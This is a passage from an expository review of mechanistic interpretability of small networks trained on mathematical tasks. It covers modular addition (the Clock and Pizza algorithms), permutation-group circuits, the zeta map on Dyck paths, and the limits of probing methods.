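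From these results they propose rules of thumb for which concepts a narrow model will encode. A concept is more likely to appear if it simplifies the task for many inputs. For example, commutativity applies to every product in a cyclic group, whereas the identity rule covers only $2|G|-1$ of the $|G|^2$ products in a group with $|G|$ elements. The concept should also have a form that existing tools can detect, although this rule is about what researchers will find rather than what the network learns. Since the structure varies between runs, they recommend training many networks, even after one reaches high accuracy.

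The subgroup results fit the first rule less well, because it isn't obvious how subgroup membership helps with multiplication. Perhaps some networks break a large group into smaller pieces, as studies that reconstruct networks' complete algorithms have suggested. Kvinge and colleagues acknowledge that they knew which concepts to look for, which avoids the hardest part of using a network for discovery.

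### A probe that led to a formula

Probes are more convincing when they lead to something more specific than a score. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained a small transformer to distinguish elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation that has finitely many rational solutions if its rank is 0 and infinitely many otherwise. The input was 128 numbers that record how many solutions the equation has modulo each of the first 128 primes.

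A linear probe on just 20 of the 512 units in one layer separated the two ranks with a score of 0.992, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network's output weights scored only 0.956 with the same units, so the probe extracted more than the network used. Konda then examined the input weights of the most informative unit. They closely followed $\log(p)/p$, with a correlation of 0.95. This is the weight given to each prime $p$ in the Mestre–Nagao sum, an established way to estimate the rank. A probe score alone could not have identified this formula in the weights.

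### Quaternion algebras and the Hilbert symbol

A small experiment with another number-theoretic classifier found nothing. A quaternion algebra is a four-dimensional number system built from two non-zero whole numbers $a$ and $b$, with units $i$ and $j$ that satisfy

$$i^2 = a, \qquad j^2 = b, \qquad ij = -ji.$$

With rational coefficients, there are two possibilities. Either every non-zero element has an inverse, which makes it a division algebra, or the system is the algebra of 2 × 2 matrices in disguise. It is a matrix algebra exactly when

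$$ax^2 + by^2 = z^2$$

has a rational solution other than zero. For $a = 5$ and $b = -1$ there is one, $x = 1$, $y = 2$, $z = 1$. For $a = 3$ and $b = -1$ there is none, because −1 is not a square modulo 3.

The Hilbert symbol at a prime $p$ is 1 if the equation has a non-zero solution in the $p$-adic numbers, a number system based on divisibility by $p$, and −1 if it has none. *Identifying the matrix ring* (2010) explains that computing this symbol amounts to recognising a matrix algebra over the $p$-adic numbers. By a classical theorem, the original algebra is a matrix algebra exactly when the symbol is 1 at every prime and the equation has a non-zero real solution. A network that sorted quaternion algebras correctly might therefore compute Hilbert symbols as an intermediate step.

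The experimenter trained a three-layer network on $a$, $b$ and their prime factorisations, then ran 2,000 new pairs through it. The experimenter used 80% of these pairs to train linear and non-linear probes to predict the symbol at each of the first five primes from the activations of two layers, and the other 20% to test them. Every probe was less accurate than the majority baseline of always answering 1. The experimenter concluded that the network was probably using some other mechanism.

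However, a probe can score below this baseline and still detect the symbol. The linear probes used class balancing, which gives the rare answer −1 as much total weight in training as the common answer 1. Suppose 920 of 1,000 pairs have symbol 1, and a balanced probe is right for 80% of each class. Its accuracy is 80%, below the 92% from always answering 1. But it finds 64 of the 80 rare cases, and being right this often on both classes requires information about the symbol. A fairer measure is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which is 80% for this probe and 50% for always answering 1.

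The sample was also small for such an uneven property. The symbol at an odd prime is always 1 when the prime divides neither $a$ nor $b$, and for random whole numbers the symbol at 11 is −1 in only about 8% of pairs. That would leave roughly 130 pairs with symbol −1 for training and 32 for testing. A non-linear probe without class balancing could have matched the baseline by always predicting 1. If it did worse on new pairs, it had probably overfitted the training sample.

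The experimenter proposed instead that the network applies a theorem of Legendre, which determines whether the equation has a solution by checking which numbers are squares modulo the prime factors of the coefficients. This would explain why earlier versions of the network did poorly without the factorisations. But the two explanations hardly differ, because a network that followed Legendre would compute many of the same values as one that computed the Hilbert symbol. If an odd prime $p$ divides $a$ exactly once and does not divide $b$, the symbol at $p$ is 1 when $b$ is a square modulo $p$ and −1 when it isn't.

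Cruder shortcuts would also need the factorisations. If $a$ and $b$ have few prime factors, the Hilbert symbol can be −1 at fewer primes, so a matrix algebra is more likely. If both numbers are negative, the algebra is always a division algebra. A network could use these two facts to beat chance without computing any Hilbert symbols.

### What a failed probe can show

According to Barez and colleagues, a probe may have low accuracy because the information is absent or because the probe is too weak to extract it. The second reason could apply to Hilbert symbols. When an odd prime divides both $a$ and $b$ once, the symbol is a product of several factors, each 1 or −1. Suppose two hidden units store two such factors, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe for their product learns weights of zero because neither unit alone is correlated with the product, even though multiplying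 them gives the exact answer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the presence of information from its linear decodability, and adds that extracting the same information can require very different amounts of data or probe complexity.

A stronger probe doesn't always help. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves this with a simple example in which the activations store a quantity $M$ only as $M^2$. Suppose $M$ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. An activation of 4 means $M$ is either −2 or 2, so the guess that minimizes the expected squared error is 0. The same is true for an activation of 1, so even the best possible probe has an $R^2$ of 0.

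Activations can affect a network's output even when probes find little information in them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image networks that count objects, patching the objects' middle-layer activations changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little information about the count from those activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined vectors that steer a language model towards a task when added to its activations. In ten cases, simpler readouts could not decode the task's information. A non-linear probe recovered it in five of them, but no decoder did in the other five.

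A failed probe is more informative if the researcher shows that it would have detected a signal. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, did this with language models that reason in writing before they answer. At certain points in the reasoning, their probe identified the final answer 22% of the time, against 19% by chance. They then planted an artificial answer signal in the same hidden vectors, and the probe recovered it even at a tenth of full strength. The probe was therefore probably sensitive enough, though the network could encode its answer in a different form from the planted signal. In another experiment, one probe failed to train reliably, and Han and colleagues did not count that as evidence that the information was missing.

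The quaternion experiment could use the same check. The experimenter could add a small fixed vector to the activations of every pair whose symbol at 3 is −1, then shrink the vector to find the weakest signal the probes can detect. The experimenter could also probe for something the network certainly received, such as whether 3 divides $a$. If the probes passed both checks on a larger sample and still failed to find the symbols, that would be good evidence against a simple code for them in those two layers of that network.

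## When can a complete algorithm be read off a network?

A probe or a similarity map can show that a network's activations contain some piece of mathematics, but not how the network gets from its inputs to its answer. To recover a complete algorithm, researchers have to state what each part of the network computes, then show that the network still works when the stated computations replace the original ones. They have come closest with small networks that add numbers on a clock face or multiply permutations, but even there, different teams have described different algorithms for almost identical networks.

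### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network had a single layer with 512 hidden units and four attention heads, which move information between positions in the input. It learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data and then climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

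The clue to the algorithm was that the activations rose and fell in regular waves as $a$ or $b$ increased. A Fourier transform, which writes any list of numbers as a sum of waves, showed that the vectors encoding the input numbers used only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of those six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. (A wave of frequency 14 repeats 14 times as the input runs from 0 to 112.) From this, Nanda and colleagues worked out the following algorithm for addition modulo $p$:

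1. For each key frequency $k$, place $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi ka/p$, and store the cosine and sine of that angle. Do the same for $b$.
2. Add the two angles with the identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$ and the matching one for the sine.
3. Give every possible answer $c$ a score that is high when its angle is close to the angle of $a+b$, and add up the scores over all the key frequencies:

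$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

4. Output the answer with the highest score.

A number's position on the circle depends only on its remainder after division by $p$, because adding $p$ moves it a whole number of turns, back to the same point. For example, with $p = 5$, $a = 3$, $b = 4$ and the single frequency $k = 1$, the sum is 7, so the answer should be 2.

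| Candidate $c$ | Angle, $72° \times (7 - c)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 504° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 432° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 360° | 1 |
| 3 | 288° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 |

One frequency is enough here, but modulo 113 the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, which would leave almost no margin for error. If we add the waves at the five frequencies the network used, with equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59, because the waves all peak at the correct answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

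Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with the formulas. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the output scores. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing those units' activations with the formulas raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. The output depended on only ten directions in the hidden layer, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

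Deleting most of the network's activity probably improves it because some of that activity was left over from memorising the training pairs. Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues measured how well saved copies of the network did with only the five frequencies. The algorithm formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed the memorised answers. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism, so the measures explain a jump after it has happened. They also show that two copies of a network, both with perfect training accuracy, can work quite differently depending on when training stopped.

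### The Clock and the Pizza

Step 2 multiplies $\cos x$ by $\cos y$, which is hard for a layer that only adds up weighted inputs and cuts off negative values. Attention can do it, because it multiplies one part of the input by a weight that depends on another. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention weights at a constant value. The network still learned to add perfectly, this time modulo 59, and still placed the numbers on circles, but it used a different algorithm from the one Nanda and colleagues had found. Zhong and colleagues named the earlier algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

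The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the points for $a$ and $b$, which only requires addition. The midpoint lies at half the angle of $a+b$, or directly opposite. To double the angle, the network can use absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. This also removes the ambiguity, since opposite points give the same result. But the midpoint is closer to the centre when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle, and this weakens the score for each frequency:

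$$\text{score}(c) = \left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Three sums modulo 5 illustrate the difference. The correct answer to each is 2, and $k = 1$ again.

| Sum | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.31 |

The two algorithms give the same answers, but we can tell them apart by checking whether the score of the correct answer depends on $a-b$. In the network with constant attention, it clearly did. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the output scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. A formula that describes the wrong mechanism can therefore still fit well enough to convince someone who has no alternative in mind.

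Another test compared the output's gradients with respect to the two input vectors. The Pizza algorithm adds these vectors before doing anything else, so making the same small change to either one has the same effect on the output. The two gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in the ordinary one.

The Pizza algorithm has trouble with pairs of numbers on nearly opposite sides of a circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. The constant-attention network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% of the time with three. Pairs that are far apart on one circle may be close together on another, so combining several copies of the algorithm can compensate for the errors of each.

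Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between none and full. Weak attention mostly led to the Pizza algorithm and strong attention to the Clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had input vectors that formed clean circles. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which they left for later study. So Nanda and colleagues found a real algorithm, but a researcher cannot assume that another network with perfect accuracy on the same task will use it.

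### Matrices or cosets?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tried to extend the Clock algorithm from addition to all finite groups. They used representations, which assign a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In a clock-face group, the matrices can be rotations. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and for a rotation by the angle $\theta$ it is $2\cos\theta$, so the cosine score in modular addition is a trace up to a constant factor.

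"A Toy Model of Universality" proposes that a network trained to multiply two group elements, $a$ and $b$, looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ that represent them, multiplies these matrices, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by the trace of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$. When $c$ is correct, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

Their main example was $S_5$, the permutations of five objects. Its standard representation uses $4 \times 4$ matrices, and the trace of a permutation's matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus 1. A candidate's score is therefore the number of objects it sends to the same place as the correct answer does, minus 1. The correct answer scores 4, and wrong answers score at most 2, because two different permutations of five objects cannot agree on exactly four.

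In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, the traces of two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. One was the standard representation and the other recorded whether a permutation is even or odd. Removing the remaining 15% did not change the loss, but removing the part of the hidden layer that held the product matrix $\rho(a)\rho(b)$ of the standard representation raised it from about 0.000002 to 7.55. This product matrix accounted for only 11% of the variance in the hidden units for that representation, so PCA could easily have missed it. The separate matrices for $a$ and $b$ accounted for 77%, although the network did not use them directly for its output.

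Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture and disagreed. They found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, except for the even-or-odd representation. Instead, they noticed that each permutation's input to a hidden unit took only a few distinct values and was nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup. For example, the permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup of $S_5$, and those that send object 5 to position 1 form one of its cosets.

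Stander and colleagues describe an idealised unit that helps detect whether the product of two permutations sends object 5 to position 1. Suppose that the permutation applied first sends object 5 to position $q$, and that the one applied second moves whatever is in position $p$ to position 1. The product sends 5 to position 1 exactly when $p = q$. The unit assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions and outputs

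$$\max(0,\, v_p - v_q).$$

For $p = 1$ and $q = 4$, the output is 4 − (−2) = 6, so the product does not send 5 to position 1. When $p = q$, the output is 0. It is also 0 for $p = 4$ and $q = 1$, because the difference is then negative. A companion unit with the signs reversed gives a positive output in that case, and together the two compute $|v_p - v_q|$, just as the hand-built network computes the distance between two numbers. There are units like these for all 25 combinations of object and position. Each can rule out some permutations, and together they leave only the correct product.

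To test this, Stander and colleagues removed every unit whose values did not follow cosets. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of their 128 networks for $S_5$ and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. They also replaced the units' usual cut-off at zero with the absolute value, so that each unit computes what a pair would. The average loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$, as the coset account predicts. Every network had at least two units that distinguished even from odd permutations. This fits with the results of Kvinge and colleagues, who could decode the subgroup of even permutations from some of their transformers.

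The output scores could not show which account was right, because both predict the same ranking of answers. A network that counts how many of these cosets contain both the candidate and the correct answer is counting the objects that both permutations send to the same place, and this number is 1 plus the trace of the standard representation. Stander and colleagues similarly argue that most of the evidence from Chughtai and colleagues fits either explanation.

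### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described the individual units correctly but had left out how they fit together. The standard representation contains five evenly spaced vectors that its matrices permute. Projecting these vectors onto a line gives five values, like the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 above. A unit built this way follows cosets and also belongs to a single representation. The networks that Wu and colleagues could explain had units for all 25 combinations, and these units all used the same five values.

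This last condition explains why such a network works for every input. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ are the permutations to multiply, with $y$ applied first. For each candidate answer $c$, let $\pi = x^{-1}cy^{-1}$, which changes nothing exactly when $c$ is correct. Adding up the contributions of all 25 units gives, apart from a constant and a scale factor,

$$\text{score}(c) = -\sum_{q=1}^{5} \max\big(0,\, v_{\pi(q)} - v_q\big).$$

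The correct answer scores 0, and every wrong answer scores below 0 because it moves some position to one with a higher value. With the five values above, the best wrong answer swaps two neighbouring values and scores −2. This gap of 2 is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so checking one pair is enough. If each unit could have its own five values, as the coset account allows, checking one pair might not be enough.

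Wu and colleagues used this to grade explanations. Their program takes a trained network and a proposed explanation, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it calculates the correct answer's lead in the idealised network and how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones. If the lead is 10 and the difference in scores can change it by at most 6, the real network must also be right, but if the difference could change it by 12, the real network might be wrong. The share of inputs that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy.

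They trained 100 networks on $S_5$ and compared three ways of obtaining a guarantee.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Use the account of Wu and colleagues | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Use cosets alone | 0% | not given |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and almost zero for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that their explanation was faulty for 45 of them. Some of these used different values in different units, and others lacked some of the combinations. They still multiplied permutations correctly, so they must have worked in a way the explanation didn't cover. An average over ablation results could easily have hidden this problem.

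The guarantee is valuable as a measure of understanding, because a shortcut can be both fast and correct only if the explanation captures something real. Nobody needs it in practice, since testing every input takes only two seconds. A guarantee of 0% may mean that the explanation is wrong, or just that the program made pessimistic assumptions about whatever the explanation left out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the second may be true of the coset explanation. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network to which the coset explanation could not apply. The results went in the same direction as before, so passing those tests is only weak evidence for cosets.

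The new account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. $S_5$ has two representations with $4 \times 4$ matrices, and they had expected networks to learn both equally often, but networks learned the standard one much more often. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest set of vectors that the matrices permute has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other. The number of units in a complete circuit is the square of the set's size, so the standard representation needs 25 units and the other needs 100.

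### One algorithm behind several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are versions of a single method. The method is modeled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that the remainders of a number from 0 to 90 modulo 7 and modulo 13 determine the number. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the number down to a coset, and only one number belongs to both cosets.

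The theorem doesn't apply directly when the modulus is prime, because there are no smaller factors to use. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets. Modulo 7, for example, a wave of frequency 2 with a peak at 0 is positive at 0, 3 and 4, while a wave of frequency 1 with the same peak is positive at 0, 1 and 6. The only number at which both are positive is 0. On this view, each hidden unit supports a group of possible answers that includes the correct one, and the output layer finds the answer with the most support.

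This leads to a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose a network uses $m$ frequencies chosen at random to add modulo $n$. McCracken and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $\rho$, the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For a lead of a tenth with 90% probability, this gives six frequencies when $n = 113$ and only 13 when $n$ is a million. In experiments by McCracken and colleagues, the number of frequencies grew roughly like the logarithm of $n$, except that networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable input vectors learned all of the roughly $n/2$ frequencies. Adding either a layer or trainable input vectors reduced the number sharply, and the researchers say they don't know why.

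Tests of the account covered far more networks than earlier teams had studied, with one to four layers and both prime and composite moduli. In plain layered networks, replacing the hidden units with simple waves preserved 100% accuracy. Transformers were less tidy because the units in deeper layers often mixed waves in $a$ and $b$ with waves in $a+b$.

McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that run the same search method with different data structures. The comparison is fair, but the two still differ in the way Zhong and colleagues found, since the Pizza gives a weak score to 0 + 2 and the Clock doesn't. Whether we count them as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail we want the description to predict. McCracken and colleagues trained networks only on modular addition, so their proposal that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on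 any finite group is a conjecture. For permutations, they rely on the coset circuits of Stander and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues had found to be incomplete.

### Dyck paths and the zeta map

In all these cases, the researchers already knew several good ways to compute the answer and wanted to understand the network. Huang, Jackson and Lee instead wanted to use the network to find a new algorithm for mathematicians.

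A Dyck path is a sequence of $n$ upward steps and $n$ downward steps that never drops below its starting height. If 1 stands for up and 0 for down, 110100 is a Dyck path and 100110 is not, because its third step goes below the starting height. The level of a step is the height at which it ends, so the levels of 110100 are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0.

The zeta map turns each Dyck path into a Dyck path of the same length, and never turns two different paths into the same one. It is important because it connects two formulas for a family of polynomials called the $q,t$-Catalan numbers. Both formulas add up contributions from all Dyck paths, but they use different measurements of each path. The zeta map pairs the paths so that the measurements in one formula become those in the other. Mathematicians already had several algorithms for it. One uses the area under each row of the path. Others, called sweep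 maps, go through the path repeatedly and collect the steps at one level each time.

In *From Black Box to Bijection* (2025), Huang, Jackson and Lee used all 742,900 Dyck paths with 13 upward steps as their dataset. Large transformers learned the map with over 99% accuracy, so the team looked for the smallest one that still could. They settled on one with 339,716 parameters. It has one encoder layer, which reads the path, and one decoder layer, which writes the new path step by step. Each layer has a single attention head. In repeated runs, the model reached 100% accuracy or very close to it.

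The network is too small to have stored the map as a table. An arbitrary one-to-one matching of 742,900 paths takes about 13.4 million bits to write down, and the network's 339,716 parameters, at 32 bits each, hold only 10.9 million. The network must therefore use some regularity in the map, although we can't determine which one from this comparison.

### From attention to the scaffolding map

The main evidence came from the decoder's attention, which gives every input step a weight each time the decoder writes an output step. Huang and colleagues noticed that the attention went first to the steps with the highest level, then often shifted from one downward step to the next, so that the level dropped by one each time. It ignored the upward steps throughout.

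Huang, Jackson and Lee tested the last of these by blocking all attention to upward steps, which lowered the accuracy by only 1.5%. They also trained a linear probe to read the level of each step from the encoder's activations. In the later version of their work, *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), they report that the probe was right 84% of the time. They give no baseline, but counting paths shows that always guessing the most common level at each position would be right about 56% of the time. The probe did much better, but a network that computed the levels exactly should allow a higher score.

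From these observations, they wrote down an algorithm they called the scaffolding map. It starts at the peaks, where an upward step is followed immediately by a downward step, and sends out "agents" that walk away from them.

1. Begin at the level of the highest peak.
2. Take the positions of all peaks at the current level and of all agents. Go through them from right to left and write down the digit at each one.
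3. Move every agent that was already on the path. An agent on a 0 moves one place to the right if it finds another 0 there. An agent on a 1 moves one place to the left if it finds another 1. Agents that cannot move disappear.
4. From each peak just used, send a new agent to the 0 on its right. If there is a 1 on its left, send another agent there.
5. Go down one level and return to step 2, until the new path is as long as the old one.

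For 110100, the peaks are at positions 2 and 4, both at level 2.

| Level | Positions, right to left | Digits written | Agents afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | at 5, 3 and 1 |
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | at 6 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | none |

The result is 110010. The usual definition of the zeta map gives 101100, which becomes 110010 if you read it backwards and swap the 0s and 1s. The results differ because the software that produced the training data follows another convention. Huang and colleagues proved that the two maps agree up to this reversal and swap for Dyck paths of every length. Their proof shows, level by level, that the agents visit the same steps in the same order as a reversed version of the area algorithm.

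In effect, the scaffolding map lists the steps by level, from highest to lowest, and from right to left within each level. It is therefore closely related to the sweep maps, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They found a new way to carry out a known map, starting from the peaks.

Huang and colleagues also describe the network as running a "fuzzy" version of the algorithm, citing the imperfect level probe. A more specific mismatch is that the network and the algorithm treat upward steps differently. Half of the digits in the new path come from upward steps, which the algorithm's agents visit one by one. The decoder gave those steps no attention, so the network must get these digits in some other way. Huang and colleagues also saw other solutions in networks that started from different random weights. The proof doesn't depend on how closely the network follows the algorithm. A direct test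 of the match would compare the positions the algorithm visits with those that receive the most attention, one output step at a time.

### What made recovery possible

In each of these studies, the researchers could run the network on every possible input. They could therefore replace part of it with a formula and count exactly how many answers changed, including on unusual inputs that a sample might miss.

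The researchers also had mathematics that described the activations simply. The addition network's activations are spread over hundreds of units, but a Fourier transform reduces them to five frequencies. Stander and colleagues could find the right subgroup for each unit because $S_5$ has only 156 subgroups and a computer could try them all. Neither approach would have found a structure that nobody had defined yet. The zeta map needed less theory, since the level of a step is an elementary idea, but the researchers still had to think to look for it.

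Network size and training also mattered. The addition network switched from memorising answers to using a clean algorithm only when it was trained with weight decay or a similar penalty. Clean circles became rarer in deeper networks, and Huang and colleagues reduced their transformer to one attention head before trying to interpret it.

Even so, competent teams disagreed. Ablations supported both the matrix account and the coset account of permutation networks. Researchers corrected earlier accounts when they had a rival algorithm to compare, as Zhong and colleagues did, or required a guarantee for each network separately, as Wu and colleagues did. By that standard, the full algorithm is known for some networks that add or multiply, and about half of the permutation networks remain at least partly unexplained. Huang and colleagues needed only an incomplete reading of their network's attention,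 because they could fill the gaps with their own ideas and prove that the result was correct.

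## How can patterns in activations mislead?

The teams that disagreed about permutation networks could run their networks on every possible input and replace any part with a formula. Most researchers who infer a rule from activations have less evidence, such as a probe's accuracy, a ranking of inputs or a plot with visible groups. All of these can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing about the rule.

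### The probe may have learned the property itself

A probe trains on labelled examples, so its accuracy may reflect what it learned from the labels rather than what the network computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vector that ELMo, a language model, gives every word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. Because the tags are random, a probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its part-of-speech accuracy minus its control accuracy.

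| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise nearly any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but measured against the control, they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest this may be because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

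A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of labellings a linear probe can fit. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, in general position, which means that no $d+1$ of them lie on one hyperplane. (In the plane, no three lie on a line.) The number of ways to divide them into two labelled groups that a linear probe can separate perfectly is

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

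For three points in the plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, which is every possible labelling. For four points it gives 14 out of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that fail give one pair of opposite corners one label and the other pair the other label.

The quiver network of He and colleagues has hidden vectors of 32 numbers. For $n$ such vectors in general position, a linear probe can fit $2\sum_{k=0}^{32}\binom{n-1}{k}$ of the $2^n$ possible yes-or-no labellings. With 33 points, the sum includes every binomial coefficient, so the probe can fit all $2^{33}$ labellings, even one decided by coin flips. With 66 points, the sum includes exactly half of the coefficients. By symmetry, the probe can fit $2^{65}$ of the $2^{66}$ labellings, so it fits a random labelling half the time. With 100 points, the chance falls to about 3 in 10,000. This kind of memorisation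 could therefore explain a perfect fit to a few dozen quivers, but not to thousands.

Testing the probe on new examples usually exposes memorisation, but it would not have done so with ELMo, because the same words recur in new sentences. Mathematical inputs can share parts in the same way. Kvinge and colleagues accounted for this with their random subsets of a group, since the same elements recur in new pairs. Giving each quiver a random label would be too easy a control, because no probe could predict the label of a new quiver. A better control would assign a random label to each value of a property that recurs across quivers, such as the number of vertices with only one neighbour.

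Researchers have disagreed about how to build these controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in the control, so the control may be a trivial task that rewards memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes this to the network's vectors encoding which word is present, so that the probe's success on the control comes partly from the vectors. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how much information it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. The probe's complexity adds to this total.

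*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more recent control for one shortcut. Its probes predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 real probes outperformed the ones trained on shuffled labels. Similarly, shuffling Vatne's four subtypes among quivers with the same number of vertices and arrows would show how much of the probe's accuracy depends on anything other than those counts.

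### The network may not use what a probe decodes

A selective probe can still decode something that has no effect on the output, like the unused third unit in the hand-built network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for this by deleting the property from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Their procedure had five steps:

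1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove from every activation vector the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Feed the altered vectors to the rest of the network and measure how well it predicts words.
5. As a control, remove the same number of random directions and measure again.

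BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

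BERT clearly relied on part of speech. A probe could also find where phrases start, but deleting that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt performance.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations matter, but this row is less informative. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. The phrase result also depends on the task. In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to output. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy started at 57.7% and fell by 0.8 points after they removed phrase starts, compared with 0.3 points for random directions. Information about phrase starts therefore had only a small effect when the word was hidden.

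The same test would suit the quiver network. A researcher could remove the directions that separate the four subtypes and count how often the network still recognised type D. With four classes, each round can remove up to four directions, so eight rounds could leave nothing of a 32-dimensional vector. The comparison with random directions would be essential. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, but the network might use a non-linear form of the same information.

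### Structure in untrained networks

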